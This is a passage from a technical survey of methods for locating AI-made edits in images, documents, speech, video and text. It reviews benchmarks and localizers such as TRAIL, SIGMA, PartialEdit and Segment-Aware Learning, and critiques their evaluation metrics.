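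TGIF2 has both object-shaped and random masks. On the object-shaped edits, TRAIL scored 0.81, against 0.90 for Detective SAM, but it had already scored 0.74 on the same regions before editing. On random masks, it scored 0.56 before the edit and 0.73 after. This larger increase is better evidence that TRAIL was responding to the edit, even though its final score was lower.

TRAIL also worked on patches blended in from other photographs without any generator, at about 0.85, so it doesn't depend on an AI-specific trace. It does use context from the rest of the picture, since ranking on the 80 images fell from 0.90 to 0.74 when DINOv3 processed the crops separately. TRAIL produced very poor masks for four of the 80 images, even with an ideal threshold. The edit covered 2–8% of the frame in all four, although most edits of that size came out well. Kumar and colleagues didn't test recompressed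 or resized images, which is a serious gap for photographs from social media.

### What counts as edited when the whole image is new

Instruction-based editing changes an image in response to a written request, such as "replace the chair with a stool". The user doesn't mark a region, and the editor may re-render the whole picture, so researchers have to create the masks they need to train or score a localizer.

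The simplest way to outline the edited region is the pixel comparison that Shang and colleagues use, but re-rendering also alters pixels that nobody meant to edit. With a low threshold the mask fills with this noise, and with a high one it loses subtle edits. Another way is to outline the object named in the edit instruction. This avoids the noise, but it records only what the user asked for, so if the editor also altered a bystander's face, the mask leaves it out.

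Zhuang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, propose a definition based on content: a pixel counts as edited if the identity, material, colour or role of what it shows has meaningfully changed. Their program compares the features of the original and edited images instead of their pixels, and uses the instruction as a hint about where to look. To teach it to ignore re-rendering, they also train it on photographs paired with their own autoencoder reconstructions, for which the correct mask is empty. They compared the resulting masks with those supplied with five datasets. These are the F1 scores for three of them and the average of all five:

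| How the mask is built | CoCoGlide | MagicBrush | DEAL-300K | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel difference, best fixed threshold on average | 92.3% | 74.9% | 28.0% | 71.1% |
| Instruction only | 84.5% | 39.0% | 43.1% | 59.3% |
| *SIGMA*, both combined | 95.6% | 89.0% | 76.4% | 89.8% |

Pixel differences are enough to locate the edits in CoCoGlide, a set of inpainted images, but fail on DEAL-300K. The combined method is clearly better overall, but its score measures agreement with masks that other people made using their own definitions. It also needs the original image, so it can produce training data but can't be used to check a suspicious file. Zhuang and colleagues fine-tuned four older localizers on images labelled by this method, drawn from a collection of about 1.1 million. Their average F1 scores across the five datasets rose, with TruFor's going from 16% to 41%.

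Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) produced 231,000 edited images for *LocateEdit-Bench* with four open editors: Qwen-Image-Edit, Flux-Kontext, Step1X-Edit and BAGEL. The edits add an object, swap one or change an attribute such as colour. They marked each edited region using the instruction alone. ChatGPT identified the object the instruction refers to, and SAM3 outlined it. The researchers then trained eight models on images from all four editors and tested them on 24,000 other images.

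SegFormer, an ordinary segmentation network with no forensic features, did best, with an average IoU of 77%. ObjectFormer, a forensic localizer, reached 60%. Wu and colleagues conclude that localization needs an understanding of image content as well as low-level traces. That may be true, but SegFormer's lead could also come from the reference masks. Each mask is an object outline drawn by a segmentation model, so a segmentation network has an advantage in matching it, whether or not it has found any trace of editing. All the test images are edited, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often a model would outline an object in a genuine photograph.

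The benchmark reports an F1 score over all pixels pooled together and a Dice score, which is the same measure, averaged over images. ObjectFormer scores 79% on the first and 67% on the second. Large edited regions count for more in the pooled score, so the gap suggests that ObjectFormer does worse on small edits.

Wu and colleagues also trained models on one editor and tested them on the others. Most did worse on editors they hadn't trained on, and BAGEL's images were the hardest to generalize to. The researchers suggest that BAGEL, which handles image understanding and generation in a single model, leaves fewer typical traces. Compression and blur also reduced scores. At JPEG quality 75, SegFormer's average IoU fell from 77% to 72%, and slight blurring lowered the average IoU of another localizer, PSCC-Net, from 62% to 43%.

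### Finding edits or finding odd things

An edited image often contains something strange, such as a hand passing through a cup. A localizer that has learned to mark strange objects would do well on such images but miss an ordinary chair that replaced another. To measure this, Zhuang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Find the Edit When Nothing Looks Wrong?*, made two edited versions of each photograph, changing the same object in both. They used one instruction for a sensible replacement and another for a violation of physics, anatomy, function or context. A dining chair might become another chair in one version and a traffic barrier in the other.

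The same editor makes both versions with the same settings. *SIGMA* draws a mask for each, and the researchers keep the pair only if the masks overlap with an IoU of at least 0.5. This process produced 47,747 sets from 6,500 photographs and four editors, each set containing a source photograph and its two edits.

Nine existing localizers, none retrained for this test, had a lower IoU on plausible edits than on anomalous ones in 26 of 27 comparisons (nine models on three photograph collections). On one collection, ObjectFormer scored 0.15 on plausible edits and 0.20 on anomalous ones, a relative drop of 28%. The drop varied a lot between models. For FMAE, the most accurate, it was 5% on one collection and 18% on another.

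The anomalous edits might simply have been larger or changed the pixels more. The researchers checked both possibilities by keeping only closely matched pairs:

| Pairs compared | Share of test pairs kept | Comparisons with lower IoU on plausible edits |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 26 of 27 |
| Similar change in pixel values | 28.4% | 25 of 27 |
| Similar edited area | 42.0% | 26 of 27 |

The count was also 26 of 27 with masks built from pixel differences, so the result doesn't depend on *SIGMA*. However, the 27 comparisons share images and editors, so they are much weaker evidence than 27 independent comparisons would be.

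In the most convincing check, three experts looked at 500 pairs of plausible and anomalous edits and found that the editor had produced the requested oddity in 372. In those pairs, all nine localizers did better on the anomalous edit than on the plausible one, but in the other 128, only three did. ObjectFormer scored 0.14 on plausible edits and 0.22 on anomalous ones when the oddity was visible, but 0.19 and 0.15 when it wasn't. The gap therefore appears mostly when the oddity is visible, although the editor may also have made weaker edits when it failed to produce the oddity.

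Zhuang and colleagues also tested localizers on 500 unedited photographs that look strange because of perspective or overlap. Depending on the localizer, 1.8% to 100% of these photographs had at least one falsely marked pixel, and the falsely marked area averaged 0.4% to 12% of the image. Without matching figures for ordinary photographs, it's unclear how much the strange appearance contributed to these errors.

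The best average IoU on plausible edits in any collection was 0.27, so these localizers missed or misplaced most of the edited area whether or not the edit looked plausible. ObjectFormer averaged 0.60 on *LocateEdit-Bench* after training on the editors in the test, but only 0.15 to 0.19 on the plausible edits here without such training. The datasets and masks differ, but the size of the gap suggests that familiarity with the editor matters much more than whether the result looks odd.

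### Explanations in words

A mask marks the region a model has flagged as edited but doesn't explain why. Vision-language models, which take in images and produce text, can add an explanation, such as "the shadow under the cup falls the wrong way". This is useful to a moderator or a judge if the explanation is true and the model's verdict depends on it.

In *Can Vision-Language Models Reason about AI Edits in Images?*, Udayanga, Chen and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-VL, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to locate edits. The model writes several answers for each image. Each answer contains reasoning, followed by either a box around the edit or a statement that there is none. An answer earns one reward for using the right format and another for accuracy. The accuracy reward is the IoU between the predicted and true boxes for an edited image, and a fixed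 amount for correctly accepting a genuine one. A separate model then uses the reasoning and the box to draw a detailed mask.

Neither reward depends on the reasoning, so an answer with a correct box scores the same whether its reason is sound or invented. The researchers show examples in which the text mentions forensic clues, but they don't measure how often the clues are real.

On MagicBrush, the system correctly classified 95% of images as edited or genuine, but its average IoU was only 0.14. It usually reached the right verdict while outlining the wrong area, or only a small part of the right one. An explanation that describes that area is therefore unlikely to be the reason for the correct verdict. The model may be responding to something that extends across the whole picture, as many whole-image detectors do, but the experiment doesn't test this. On AutoSplice, accuracy was lower, at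 84%, but the system located edits much better, with an average IoU of 0.51.

*Rethinking VLMs for Image Forgery Detection and Localization* (2026) checks explanations more directly, by having people compare systems' explanations and masks and having GPT-5 grade them against the true mask and a reference explanation. This can show that a description doesn't match the edit, but not whether the detector used the clue it described, since it could reach its verdict another way and still describe the image correctly. *Explainable Deepfake Detection with Feature-robust Augmentation and Evidence-grounded Explanation Optimization* (2026) notes that explanations of altered faces often leave out real evidence or add irrelevant details, and trains its model to prefer accurate explanations.

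*EviDet* (2026) notes that a map of a model's attention shows where the model takes in information, which may differ from what decides its verdict. Its method keeps or removes parts of the image evidence during training so that the detector learns to mark the regions its decision relies on. A second model then writes an explanation based on those regions. Until a system passes a test of this kind, its explanation is best treated as a suggestion to check by eye, however fluent the text.

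### Receipts, invoices and identity papers

An edit to a document may change only one digit in a total. *VeriOrigin* (2026), a paper on a watermarking system, reports the size of the edits in AIForge-Doc, a 2026 benchmark of AI-forged financial documents and forms. In a random sample of 100 page pairs, the altered fields covered between 0.02% and 5.3% of the page, with a median of 0.8%. When the page is resized to 512 by 512 pixels, the median field has about 2,100 pixels and the smallest about 50, roughly a 7 by 7 square.

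Several of the designs above are too coarse for this. One cell of TRAIL's grid covers 0.13% of the image, so the smallest field would fill about a sixth of a cell. ReGFLoW's cells are three times as large, and the median field would fill only two of them. MSN classifies an image as altered only if the altered region covers at least 0.2% of the pixels, so it would miss an edit confined to one of the smallest fields. Processing the page in overlapping pieces at full resolution would help, but would also create many more chances for a false alarm on a genuine page.

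A localizer that looks for unusual content also has nothing to find in an altered total, because 840 looks as ordinary as 340. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of identity-document fraud, explains that generative tools learn to match the font, spacing and background that a forger once had to imitate by hand. They can also alter the portrait so that it passes as more than one person in a face check. Traces of the edits may survive in the local noise, but high-quality reprinting and lamination can suppress some of them.

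Researchers now test whether models trained on older kinds of forgery can handle AI edits to text in images. *RiSE* (2026) trains on 120,000 synthetic examples of copied, pasted and reprinted text in contracts, receipts and books. Its test sets include 1,579 scanned receipts altered with an AI text editor and 3,046 photographs of text in everyday scenes altered with eight such editors. *Beyond Natural Images* (2026) adds instruction-based editors such as FLUX.1-Kontext. Its test sets pair 2,000 genuine document images with edited versions that change only the sensitive content, keeping the layout, paper texture and camera blur. The pairing makes the test hard because a detector cannot succeed by recognising the type of document or the quality of the photograph.

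## Altered words and passages in speech and video recordings

A changed word in a recording, like a changed digit on an invoice, takes up a tiny share of the file, and it may sound ordinary. In one respect, an edit is easier to locate in a recording than in an image, because a localizer only has to find when the edit starts and stops, not trace its outline.

### Splicing and neural editing

The older way to change what somebody says is splicing. The editor cuts out part of a recording and joins in something else, such as a word from a speech synthesizer that imitates the speaker. Zhang and colleagues explain in their survey of partially edited audio that the joins can leave a sudden jump in the sound or a mismatch in the background noise. The inserted word can also be genuine speech from elsewhere. He, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulated Regions Localization For Partially Deepfake Audio*,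 note that a 2023 competition included such splices. Because these splices contain nothing synthetic, a localizer can use only the joins and mismatches to find them.

Neural speech editing generates the new words in context. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *PartialEdit*, describe the process:

1. Software aligns the transcript with the recording to find when each word occurs.
2. The encoder of an audio codec turns the recording into a sequence of tokens.
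3. The editor masks the tokens of the words that have to change.
4. A model predicts new tokens from the new transcript and the speech on both sides of the gap. VoiceCraft, one such editor, moves the gap to the end of the sequence, so that a model that works from left to right has already processed both sides.
5. The decoder turns the complete sequence back into sound.

The new word therefore fits the speaker's voice and rhythm. The decoder also rebuilds every unedited word, so the result is a regeneration. Cutting out the new word and pasting it into the original recording turns the result into a replacement, much as Photoshop restores the original pixels around an inpainted region. PartialEdit did this with the output of four speech editors. A model that predicts listener ratings gave the pasted versions average scores of 3.80 to 3.90, compared with 3.88 for the genuine recordings and 3.53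 to 3.71 for the editors' direct output.

### From sound to segments

Some systems, such as AudioSeal, StreamMark and LAVA, rely on watermarks added beforehand. Localizers that look for traces of editing usually start with a speech model pretrained on large amounts of unlabelled speech, such as wav2vec 2.0 or WavLM. The large version of WavLM turns each 20 milliseconds of sound into a list of 1,024 numbers, and a small classifier turns each list into a score. A whole-item detector has much the same parts, but it pools the lists into one summary before scoring. *WeDefense* (Zhang, Rohdin and colleagues, 2026), an open toolkit for both tasks, builds localizers by removing the pooling step.

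The software then has to join the marked frames into segments. A bare threshold can split one word into several fragments, because a few frames in the middle may score low. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fine-Grained Speech Inpainting Forensics*, handle this with a coarse pass and a fine one:

1. A window of 0.5 seconds moves along the recording in steps of 0.25 seconds, and the system marks each window that scores at least 0.6.
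2. It joins marked windows if no more than two unmarked ones lie between them.
3. It extends each region by 0.3 seconds on both sides and scores it again with windows of 0.15 seconds. The segment runs from the first to the last window that scores at least 0.7, and the system drops the region if none does.

*Split and Conquer Partial Deepfake Speech* (2026) first uses a boundary detector to mark the points where genuine and synthetic speech seem to meet. A classifier then scores each stretch between two boundaries and assigns that score to every frame in it. This produces clean segments, but if the detector misses a boundary, genuine and fake speech get the same score.

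### Test recordings that became harder

Most of this research developed around PartialSpoof, a 2021 dataset of English speech with 12,483 genuine and 108,978 partly fake utterances. According to He and colleagues, its makers replaced random segments of genuine utterances with synthetic speech, and random segments of synthetic utterances with genuine speech. The synthetic speech came from 17 systems. Early methods for locating the fake segments had an equal error rate (EER) of about 16% on this dataset. *Boundary and Intra-Segment Learning for Partial Audio Deepfake Localization* (Ye, Kang and colleagues, September 2026) proposed a method that reached 2.52%.

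Random cuts ignore where words begin and end, so the joins can be obvious. The edits in PartialEdit are more realistic. GPT-4o-mini changed one word in each sentence, or occasionally two, and each of the four editors produced 43,358 altered utterances. The genuine speech comes from the same collection that PartialSpoof uses, so unfamiliar speakers can't explain a failure on the new dataset. The researchers trained a whole-item detector on different data and measured its EER:

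| Training data | Tested on PartialSpoof | Tested on direct editor output | Tested on new word pasted into original |
|---|---|---|---|
| PartialSpoof | 2.6% | 13.0% | 23.7% |
| Direct editor output | 14.5% | 0.1% | 27.6% |
| New word pasted into original | 23.1% | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| PartialSpoof and pasted edits | 3.0% | 0.6% | 2.6% |

The second row resembles the Inpainting Exchange results for images. A detector trained on recordings that had passed entirely through the codec was almost perfect on such recordings, but did badly when only the new word had passed through it. It had probably learned to recognise the codec. The last row is more encouraging, because a detector trained on both kinds of edit worked on both.

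Codec processing also causes localizers to make errors. In another experiment, a localizer trained on pasted edits had an EER of 47%, close to chance, on recordings whose unedited words had also been through the codec. A localizer trained with codec-processed speech labelled as genuine had an EER of 5.3% on those recordings and 10.7% on pasted edits. A localizer trained on Audiobox-Speech had an EER of 0.1% on that editor's output and 22% on output from VoiceCraft, which it had not been trained on.

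Li, Alber and colleagues (2025) designed the *HQ-MPSD* dataset to keep detectors from relying on traces of the joins between real and synthetic speech. It contains 350.8 hours of speech from 550 speakers in eight languages. A synthesizer reads each sentence in the speaker's own voice, and software matches the loudness and tone of the synthetic and recorded versions. The software then replaces a few recorded words with synthetic ones, cutting at the midpoint between words and blending each join over 30 milliseconds. Some versions also have added background noise and room echo.

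Two detectors that did well on PartialSpoof had equal error rates of 51% and 57% on the English part of HQ-MPSD, where guessing gives 50%. Li and colleagues attribute the drop in performance to the lack of noticeable joins between real and synthetic speech. That is plausible, but the synthesizer, source recordings and background noise also changed, so the test can't isolate the cause.

Smooth edits in the same dataset are still detectable. One of the two detectors, TDAM, reached an EER of 0.29% on HQ-MPSD's English recordings after training on other English recordings from the dataset. On the other seven languages its EER was between 27% and 36%, even though the same synthesizer produced the fake speech. TDAM had learned a cue that was reliable in the English recordings but was not a general mark of synthetic speech.

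MIST, a dataset that Vu and colleagues released in May 2026, has shorter and more scattered edits. Each altered utterance is in one of six languages and has one to three replaced words. A language model chooses words that change the meaning, and a voice-cloning model synthesizes them. Although the paper calls this inpainting, the software generates the words separately and splices them in with a 15-millisecond fade. A replaced word lasts 0.24 seconds on average, and fake audio makes up an average of 2.8% of an utterance with one replaced word and 6.5% of an utterance with three. The paper's introduction gives a total of 598,000 utterances, but its tables list 496,989 altered and 217,880 genuine ones, which add up to 714,869.

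Vu and colleagues score whole segments instead of frames. A predicted segment counts as correct if its temporal IoU with a true one is at least 0.5, and each true segment can match only one prediction. In their example, the fake words in an 8-second recording run from 1.5 to 2.2 seconds and from 4.8 to 5.6. The localizer marks 1.4–2.3, 4.5–5.0 and 6.0–6.5. The first prediction has an IoU of 0.78, so it counts. The second has an IoU of 0.18 and the third overlaps no fake words, so neither counts. Precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.40. Scored by duration, the same output would have an F1 of 0.53 and an accuracy of 80%.

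An existing detector for fully synthetic speech, run through the two-pass method, had a segment F1 of 1.2% on MIST. After training on MIST, it averaged 29.2%, ranging from 21.9% in Vietnamese to 33.2% in English. The task is difficult partly because the matching rule is strict. A single half-second window centred on an average word has an IoU of only 0.48. Like F1 for images, segment F1 leaves out genuine recordings.

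### Finding the joins instead of the synthetic speech

If every fake segment in the training data starts and ends with a join, a localizer can do well by finding joins, which is known as the boundary shortcut. An earlier analysis, cited in *Localizing Speech Deepfakes Beyond Transitions via Segment-Aware Learning* (Mao, Huang and Qian, 2026), found that detectors concentrate on the points where real and fake speech meet. It used Grad-CAM, which estimates which parts of the input most affect a model's score.

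Mao and colleagues saw the effects of this shortcut in their own baseline, which often reacted to the start of a fake passage but then classified a long stretch of it as genuine. Looking for joins also fails when an editor blends them well, and it could cause false alarms, since an honest podcast edit or a cut between two interviews also leaves a join.

Segment-Aware Learning changes the training in two ways. First, it adds a task. Besides classifying each frame as real or fake, the model must label the frame's position as the start, middle or end of its segment, or as a segment by itself. Two classes and four positions give eight labels. The total loss is L = L_real/fake + 0.1 × L_position. To label a frame as the middle of a fake passage, the model needs information from beyond the join.

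The second change, Cross-Segment Mixing, cuts two training recordings at the same random point and attaches the beginning of one to the end of the other. If both sides of the new join are genuine, or both are fake, the frames at the join get the label "middle". The model therefore trains on joins where the audio doesn't switch between real and fake.

The method had an EER of 3.00% on PartialSpoof. On LlamaPartialSpoof, a newer English dataset in which a language model rewrote the sentences and five synthesizers voiced them, the EER was about 36%, against 43% for BAM, a localizer that concentrates on boundaries. These are the EERs as the researchers added one component at a time, always training on PartialSpoof:

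| System | PartialSpoof | LlamaPartialSpoof |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5.05% | 42.33% |
| Plus distorted training audio | 3.95% | 38.62% |
| Plus a task that models transitions | 3.81% | 36.11% |
| Plus the position task instead | 3.50% | 35.33% |
| Plus the position task and mixing | 3.32% | 35.52% |

Mixing contributed almost nothing to the improvement on LlamaPartialSpoof. Distorting the training audio, an existing technique, helped slightly more than the position task. The task that models the boundaries themselves achieved about three quarters of the position task's gain. The experiments support giving a localizer more detailed labels, but they are weaker evidence that the gain comes from ignoring the joins. A localizer with an EER of 36% is also still far from usable.

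Later work still uses boundaries. Ye and colleagues train their model on the differences between neighbouring frames, so that it can tell real-to-fake transitions from ordinary changes in sound, and on the overall character of each segment.

More suitable training data has produced larger gains. In *Robust Localization of Partially Fake Speech*, Luong, Rimon and colleagues (2025) further trained CFPRF, a localizer first trained on PartialSpoof, on 13,498 partly fake utterances from LlamaPartialSpoof. Its EER fell from 35% to 6.7% on partly fake recordings of other speakers in that dataset, and from 28% to 4.7% on Half-Truth, a Chinese dataset from a different group. Adding only genuine speech or only fully synthetic speech made the results on LlamaPartialSpoof worse. The improvement in Chinese suggests that the model learned something general about partial edits, but the experiment can't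 show whether it learned the sound of synthetic speech or a wider range of joins.

### Results by type of edit and editor

An average over a dataset can hide a kind of edit that a localizer regularly misses. Fursule, Nallaguntla and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Partial-Edit Deepfake Localization*, published in November, trained Segment-Aware Learning on PartialEdit recordings from two editors, VoiceCraft and SSR-Speech. They compared the original and edited transcripts to sort the edits. The overall F1 on fake frames was 96.2% with WavLM. This is how it breaks down:

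| Operation | VoiceCraft | SSR-Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | 99.1% | 93.5% |
| Insertion | 98.6% | 89.4% |
| Deletion | 96.4% | 79.2% |

With a different pretrained speech model, XLS-R, the F1 for SSR-Speech deletions was 75.4%. The edit operation usually mattered more than the kind of word, the change in meaning or whether the sentence had appeared in training. But the categories explain only about 1% of the variation between utterances, so they are a poor guide to whether any one edit will be missed. Fursule and colleagues don't identify the cause of the deletion gap, but edit length, the smoothness of the joins and the share of altered frames could all contribute.

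The deletion result also calls for caution, because the PartialEdit paper describes its localization task as covering only substitutions. A strict deletion leaves only a join where the missing words were, with no new speech to mark. Fursule and colleagues take their labels from the transcripts, so their "deletions" are probably passages that the editor regenerated with fewer words. If so, the 79.2% is weak evidence of how well a simple cut can be detected.

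Which editor's changes are harder to locate also varies between localizers. The PartialEdit paper's localizer, trained on all four editors, had a slightly lower EER on SSR-Speech (3.3%) than on VoiceCraft (4.1%). Fursule and colleagues' WavLM system had a much lower EER on VoiceCraft (0.75%) than on SSR-Speech (3.78%). The two localizers differed in design, training data and frame length (20 milliseconds for one and 160 for the other).

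### Why the equal error rate flatters localizers

Luong and colleagues argue that the EER hides how localizers would behave in use. Its threshold comes from the correct answers for one particular test set, whereas somebody with a suspicious recording has to choose a threshold in advance. These are their results for CFPRF, trained on PartialSpoof and scored on frames of 20 milliseconds:

| Test set | EER | Threshold at the EER | Precision at 0.5 | Recall at 0.5 | F1 at 0.5 |
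|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PartialSpoof | 7.6% | 0.09 | 94.9% | 86.9% | 90.7% |
| LlamaPartialSpoof | 43.3% | 0.88 | 72.5% | 68.5% | 70.5% |
| Half-Truth | 27.6% | 0.97 | 24.6% | 99.3% | 39.4% |

No single threshold gives all three EERs. At 0.5, the localizer marks nearly every fake frame in Half-Truth, but three quarters of the frames it marks are genuine. At 0.09, the best-balanced threshold on PartialSpoof, it would mark at least as many genuine frames. The researchers' retrained copy of CFPRF had a much better EER on Half-Truth, 15%, but its precision at 0.5 was only 35%. They recommend reporting accuracy, precision, recall and F1 at a stated threshold, with fake speech as the target class. The choice of class matters because CFPRF's published precision of 95% was calculated with *genuine* frames as the target. With fake frames as the target, Luong and colleagues got 89% at the EER threshold.

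The EER also doesn't reflect how rare edits are. In the earlier 60-second recording, a localizer with an EER of 3% would mark 19 of the 20 replaced frames and about 89 genuine ones, so fewer than one in five marked frames would be fake. Few benchmarks have edits this rare. The published precision and error rates imply that about 39% of the frames in PartialSpoof are fake, compared with 3% to 7% in MIST.

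Scores at a fixed threshold don't solve this second problem. By the same calculation, about 68% of the frames in Luong and colleagues' LlamaPartialSpoof test are fake, because the test includes fully synthetic recordings. Marking every frame as fake would give an F1 of about 81%, well above the 70.5% in the table. On this dataset, the EER of 43% better reflects how poor the results are. A threshold of 0.5 is also arbitrary, because training doesn't guarantee that a localizer's score of 0.5 means an even chance that the frame is fake. Poor results at 0.5 can come from a badly placed threshold or from an inability to tell real from fake, and the EER helps to separate the two.

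The most useful report would therefore give the EER as well as the precision and recall at a threshold chosen on other data, on recordings with a realistic share of edits. It would also state the frame length, which affects the EER. CFPRF's EER on PartialSpoof falls from 7.6% with 20-millisecond frames to 6.0% with 160-millisecond frames and 4.8% with 640-millisecond frames. Mao and colleagues compare their own result with 160-millisecond frames to CFPRF's published score with 20-millisecond frames, which makes their lead look somewhat larger than it is.

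### Generated segments in real video

Video has the same problem when someone replaces or inserts a few seconds of generated footage. In *ActivityForensics*, Bao, Luo and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite descriptions of real actions, for example changing a wave to a thumbs-up. Video generators and editors then produced the new action, guided by the frames at its start and end. The dataset has over 6,000 forged segments, most of which last less than 30% of the video.

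The researchers' localizer had an average precision of 88% when a prediction needed a temporal IoU of 0.75, but 57% at 0.95. It often found roughly the right interval but not its exact boundaries. When they trained it on one group of generation methods and tested it on another, average precision at those two thresholds was 61% and 15% in the harder direction.

Umur, Güşlü and Delibasoglu (2026), in *Detecting Temporally Localized Manipulations in Authentic Video Streams*, inserted one generated clip into each of 100 real videos. Their better method, which needs no training, looks for sudden changes between consecutive frames and marks everything between the first and last jump. It had 83% precision and 54% recall, and it left 95 of 100 genuine videos unmarked. A classifier that judged each frame separately had 31% precision, barely above the 29% of frames that were fake. The better method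 deliberately uses the boundary shortcut. It does not test whether the frames in between are fake, and in one video it marked 323 frames when only 161 were fake. Lighting changes and camera jerks can also trigger it.

Finding one forged frame is easier than finding the whole forged interval. *MARS* (Radwan and Raza, 2026) presents a detector that divides a video into clips of 64 sampled frames and averages the clips' scores. The detector also outputs how much each frame contributed to a verdict of real or fake. A reviewer can start with the frames that contributed most, but a forged frame can contribute little if other frames already determine the verdict, so the contributions don't show where the forgery ends.

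## Finding the sentences and words a language model wrote

Plain text has no equivalent of camera noise, codec traces or a join between two sounds. A sentence pasted from a chatbot has the same characters as one typed by hand. Unless the text carries a watermark, the evidence is in the choice of words, and a localizer has to estimate how likely a language model would be to produce them.

### How probable each word is

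A language model writes by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next and then picking one. Detectors run a model over a finished text and look up the probability of each token that appears. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Segmenting Human–LLM Co-authored Text via Change Point Detection*, use the score from Fast-DetectGPT, a widely used detector. It compares each token with what the model would typically have chosen at that point:

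s_t = log p(x_t) − E[log p(x̃_t)]

Here x_t is the token in the text, x̃_t is a token drawn at random from the model at the same position, and p is the model's probability for a token given everything before it. Suppose the model allows three next words, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Their scores are +0.39, −0.31 and −1.40. Text sampled from the model averages 0 in the long run, while a writer who used the three words equally often would average −0.44. In practice, people running a detector rarely know which model wrote the text, so they score it with a substitute model. This shifts the averages, but machine text still tends to score higher than human text.

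A single token gives almost no evidence of whether a model wrote it, because people also choose the likeliest word most of the time. Lu and colleagues measured this on stories, news and essays that a small Google model had partly written. When they ranked tokens by their individual scores, a machine-written token ranked above a human one 53% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A longer passage says more because the gap between the two averages stays the same while the noise in an average shrinks with the square root of its length. Suppose the gap is a quarter of the standard deviation of a single token's score, which would give a 57% ranking rate for single tokens. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, this is what happens as the passage grows:

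| Length of passage | Machine passage outscores a human one | Machine passages caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 57% | 2% |
| 25 tokens, about a sentence | 81% | 14% |
| 100 tokens, a paragraph | 96% | 57% |
| 400 tokens, most of a page | over 99.9% | 99.6% |

Real scores depend on neighbouring scores and on the subject, so evidence accumulates more slowly than this. Even under these generous assumptions, a single inserted sentence usually goes undetected. In a 600-token essay, it raises the average score by only about a quarter of that average's random variation. Testing all 24 sentences separately at the 1% threshold would catch it only 14% of the time, and would flag at least one sentence in 21% of wholly human essays.

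Li and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. If the reliability of a sentence's score grows in proportion to its length, their method finds the right number of authorship changes with high probability when

(μ_m − μ_h)² × (tokens in the shortest run) ≥ c · log(N/δ)

where μ_m and μ_h are the average machine and human scores, N is the number of sentences, δ is the permitted chance of failure and c is a constant. Halving the gap between the averages therefore quadruples the length that a passage needs. They also prove that no method working from the same scores can place a boundary much more precisely in the worst case. Finding shorter insertions therefore requires better scores, and a cleverer way of cutting up the text won't do it alone.

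### Why document verdicts mislead on mixed text

In *PaLD*, Lei, Hsu and Chen (2025) had a language model overwrite more and more of two human-written texts. After each step, they ran a classifier built on RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, that labels each text as a whole. It labeled one text human until 75% of it was machine-written, but labeled the other machine-written at 25%.

These two examples were chosen, so they don't show how often such errors happen, but the cause is general. The score rises with the share of AI text, and the verdict changes when the score crosses a fixed threshold. A writer whose own prose already scores close to the threshold needs only a little AI text to cross it, while one who starts far below it can use AI for most of the text without being flagged.

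Lei and colleagues also tried to estimate the share of a text that a machine wrote. They measured how scores are distributed at each share, then used those distributions to infer the share from a new text's score. On short stories the estimate was off by 12 percentage points on average. Intervals that contained the true share 84% of the time were 39 points wide, narrow enough to separate a light contribution from a heavy one but not much more. The method assumes that each sentence has one author, so it doesn't suit text that a model has polished throughout.

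### Classifying each sentence

The most direct way to locate machine-written text is to split the document into sentences, classify each one and merge neighbours with the same label. The merging step can also correct errors, for example by giving a group of sentences the label that most of them received.

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting AI-Generated Sentences in Human-AI Collaborative Hybrid Texts*, compared ways of grouping the sentences. They used CoAuthor, a collection of 1,445 texts that 63 people wrote with suggestions from GPT-3, which they could accept, edit or reject. Each sentence was human, machine-written or collaborative. The scores below are Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement with the true labels and 1 is perfect agreement, for the best classifier:

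| Average run by one author | Average number of changes | Each sentence alone | Segments found by a model | True segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 sentences | 13.7 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 3 to 6 sentences | 9.9 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Over 6 sentences | 4.2 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.65 |

SegFormer, a text-segmentation system unrelated to the image network of the same name, found the segments. Grouping sentences into segments made results worse when authorship changed often. A missed boundary puts human and machine sentences into one segment, so the segment's single label must be wrong for some of them. An unnecessary boundary only gives the classifier less text per segment. Grouping began to help once runs of sentences by the same author were longer than six sentences, but nearly half of the test documents had average runs of three or fewer.

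Even with perfect segments, the best overall kappa was 0.52. Zeng and colleagues think the writers made the model's text harder to detect by keeping the suggestions they liked and editing some of them.

Lei and colleagues' own localizer avoids scoring short sentences individually by pooling them, even when they aren't adjacent. It tries every way of dividing the text's sentences into two groups, joins the sentences in each group, and keeps the division with the largest difference between the groups' scores. Ten sentences allow 1,022 divisions, which took about 30 seconds to check. On stories in which GPT-4o had filled in randomly chosen sentences, the localizer labelled 83% of sentences correctly, against 65% for the best method that scored them one at a time. It got every sentence right in 25% of the texts, compared with at most 7% for the sentence-by-sentence methods.

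### Labelling words as a sequence

A sentence classifier can't mark half a sentence. Other systems label every token or word, using the whole document as context.

In *HACo-Det*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of co-written text with a label for every word and adapted seven document detectors to it. Detectors that rely on probability scores averaged an F1 of only 0.46. Models fine-tuned on labelled examples did better and generalised better to other kinds of text, but Su and colleagues still consider the problem far from solved.

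Info-Mask, the system that Teja, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *DAMASHA*, propose, works in four steps:

1. Two pretrained language models turn each token into a list of features.
2. The system computes five measures of style around each token: how predictable it is, its part of speech, the density of punctuation, the variety of vocabulary and readability.
3. A small network converts these measures into a weight for each token, which strengthens or weakens the token's features.
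4. A conditional random field chooses the labels. It gives each possible sequence a total score, made up of how well each label fits its token and how plausible each pair of neighbouring labels is. The sequence with the highest total wins, so a lone "machine" label in the middle of human text needs strong support.

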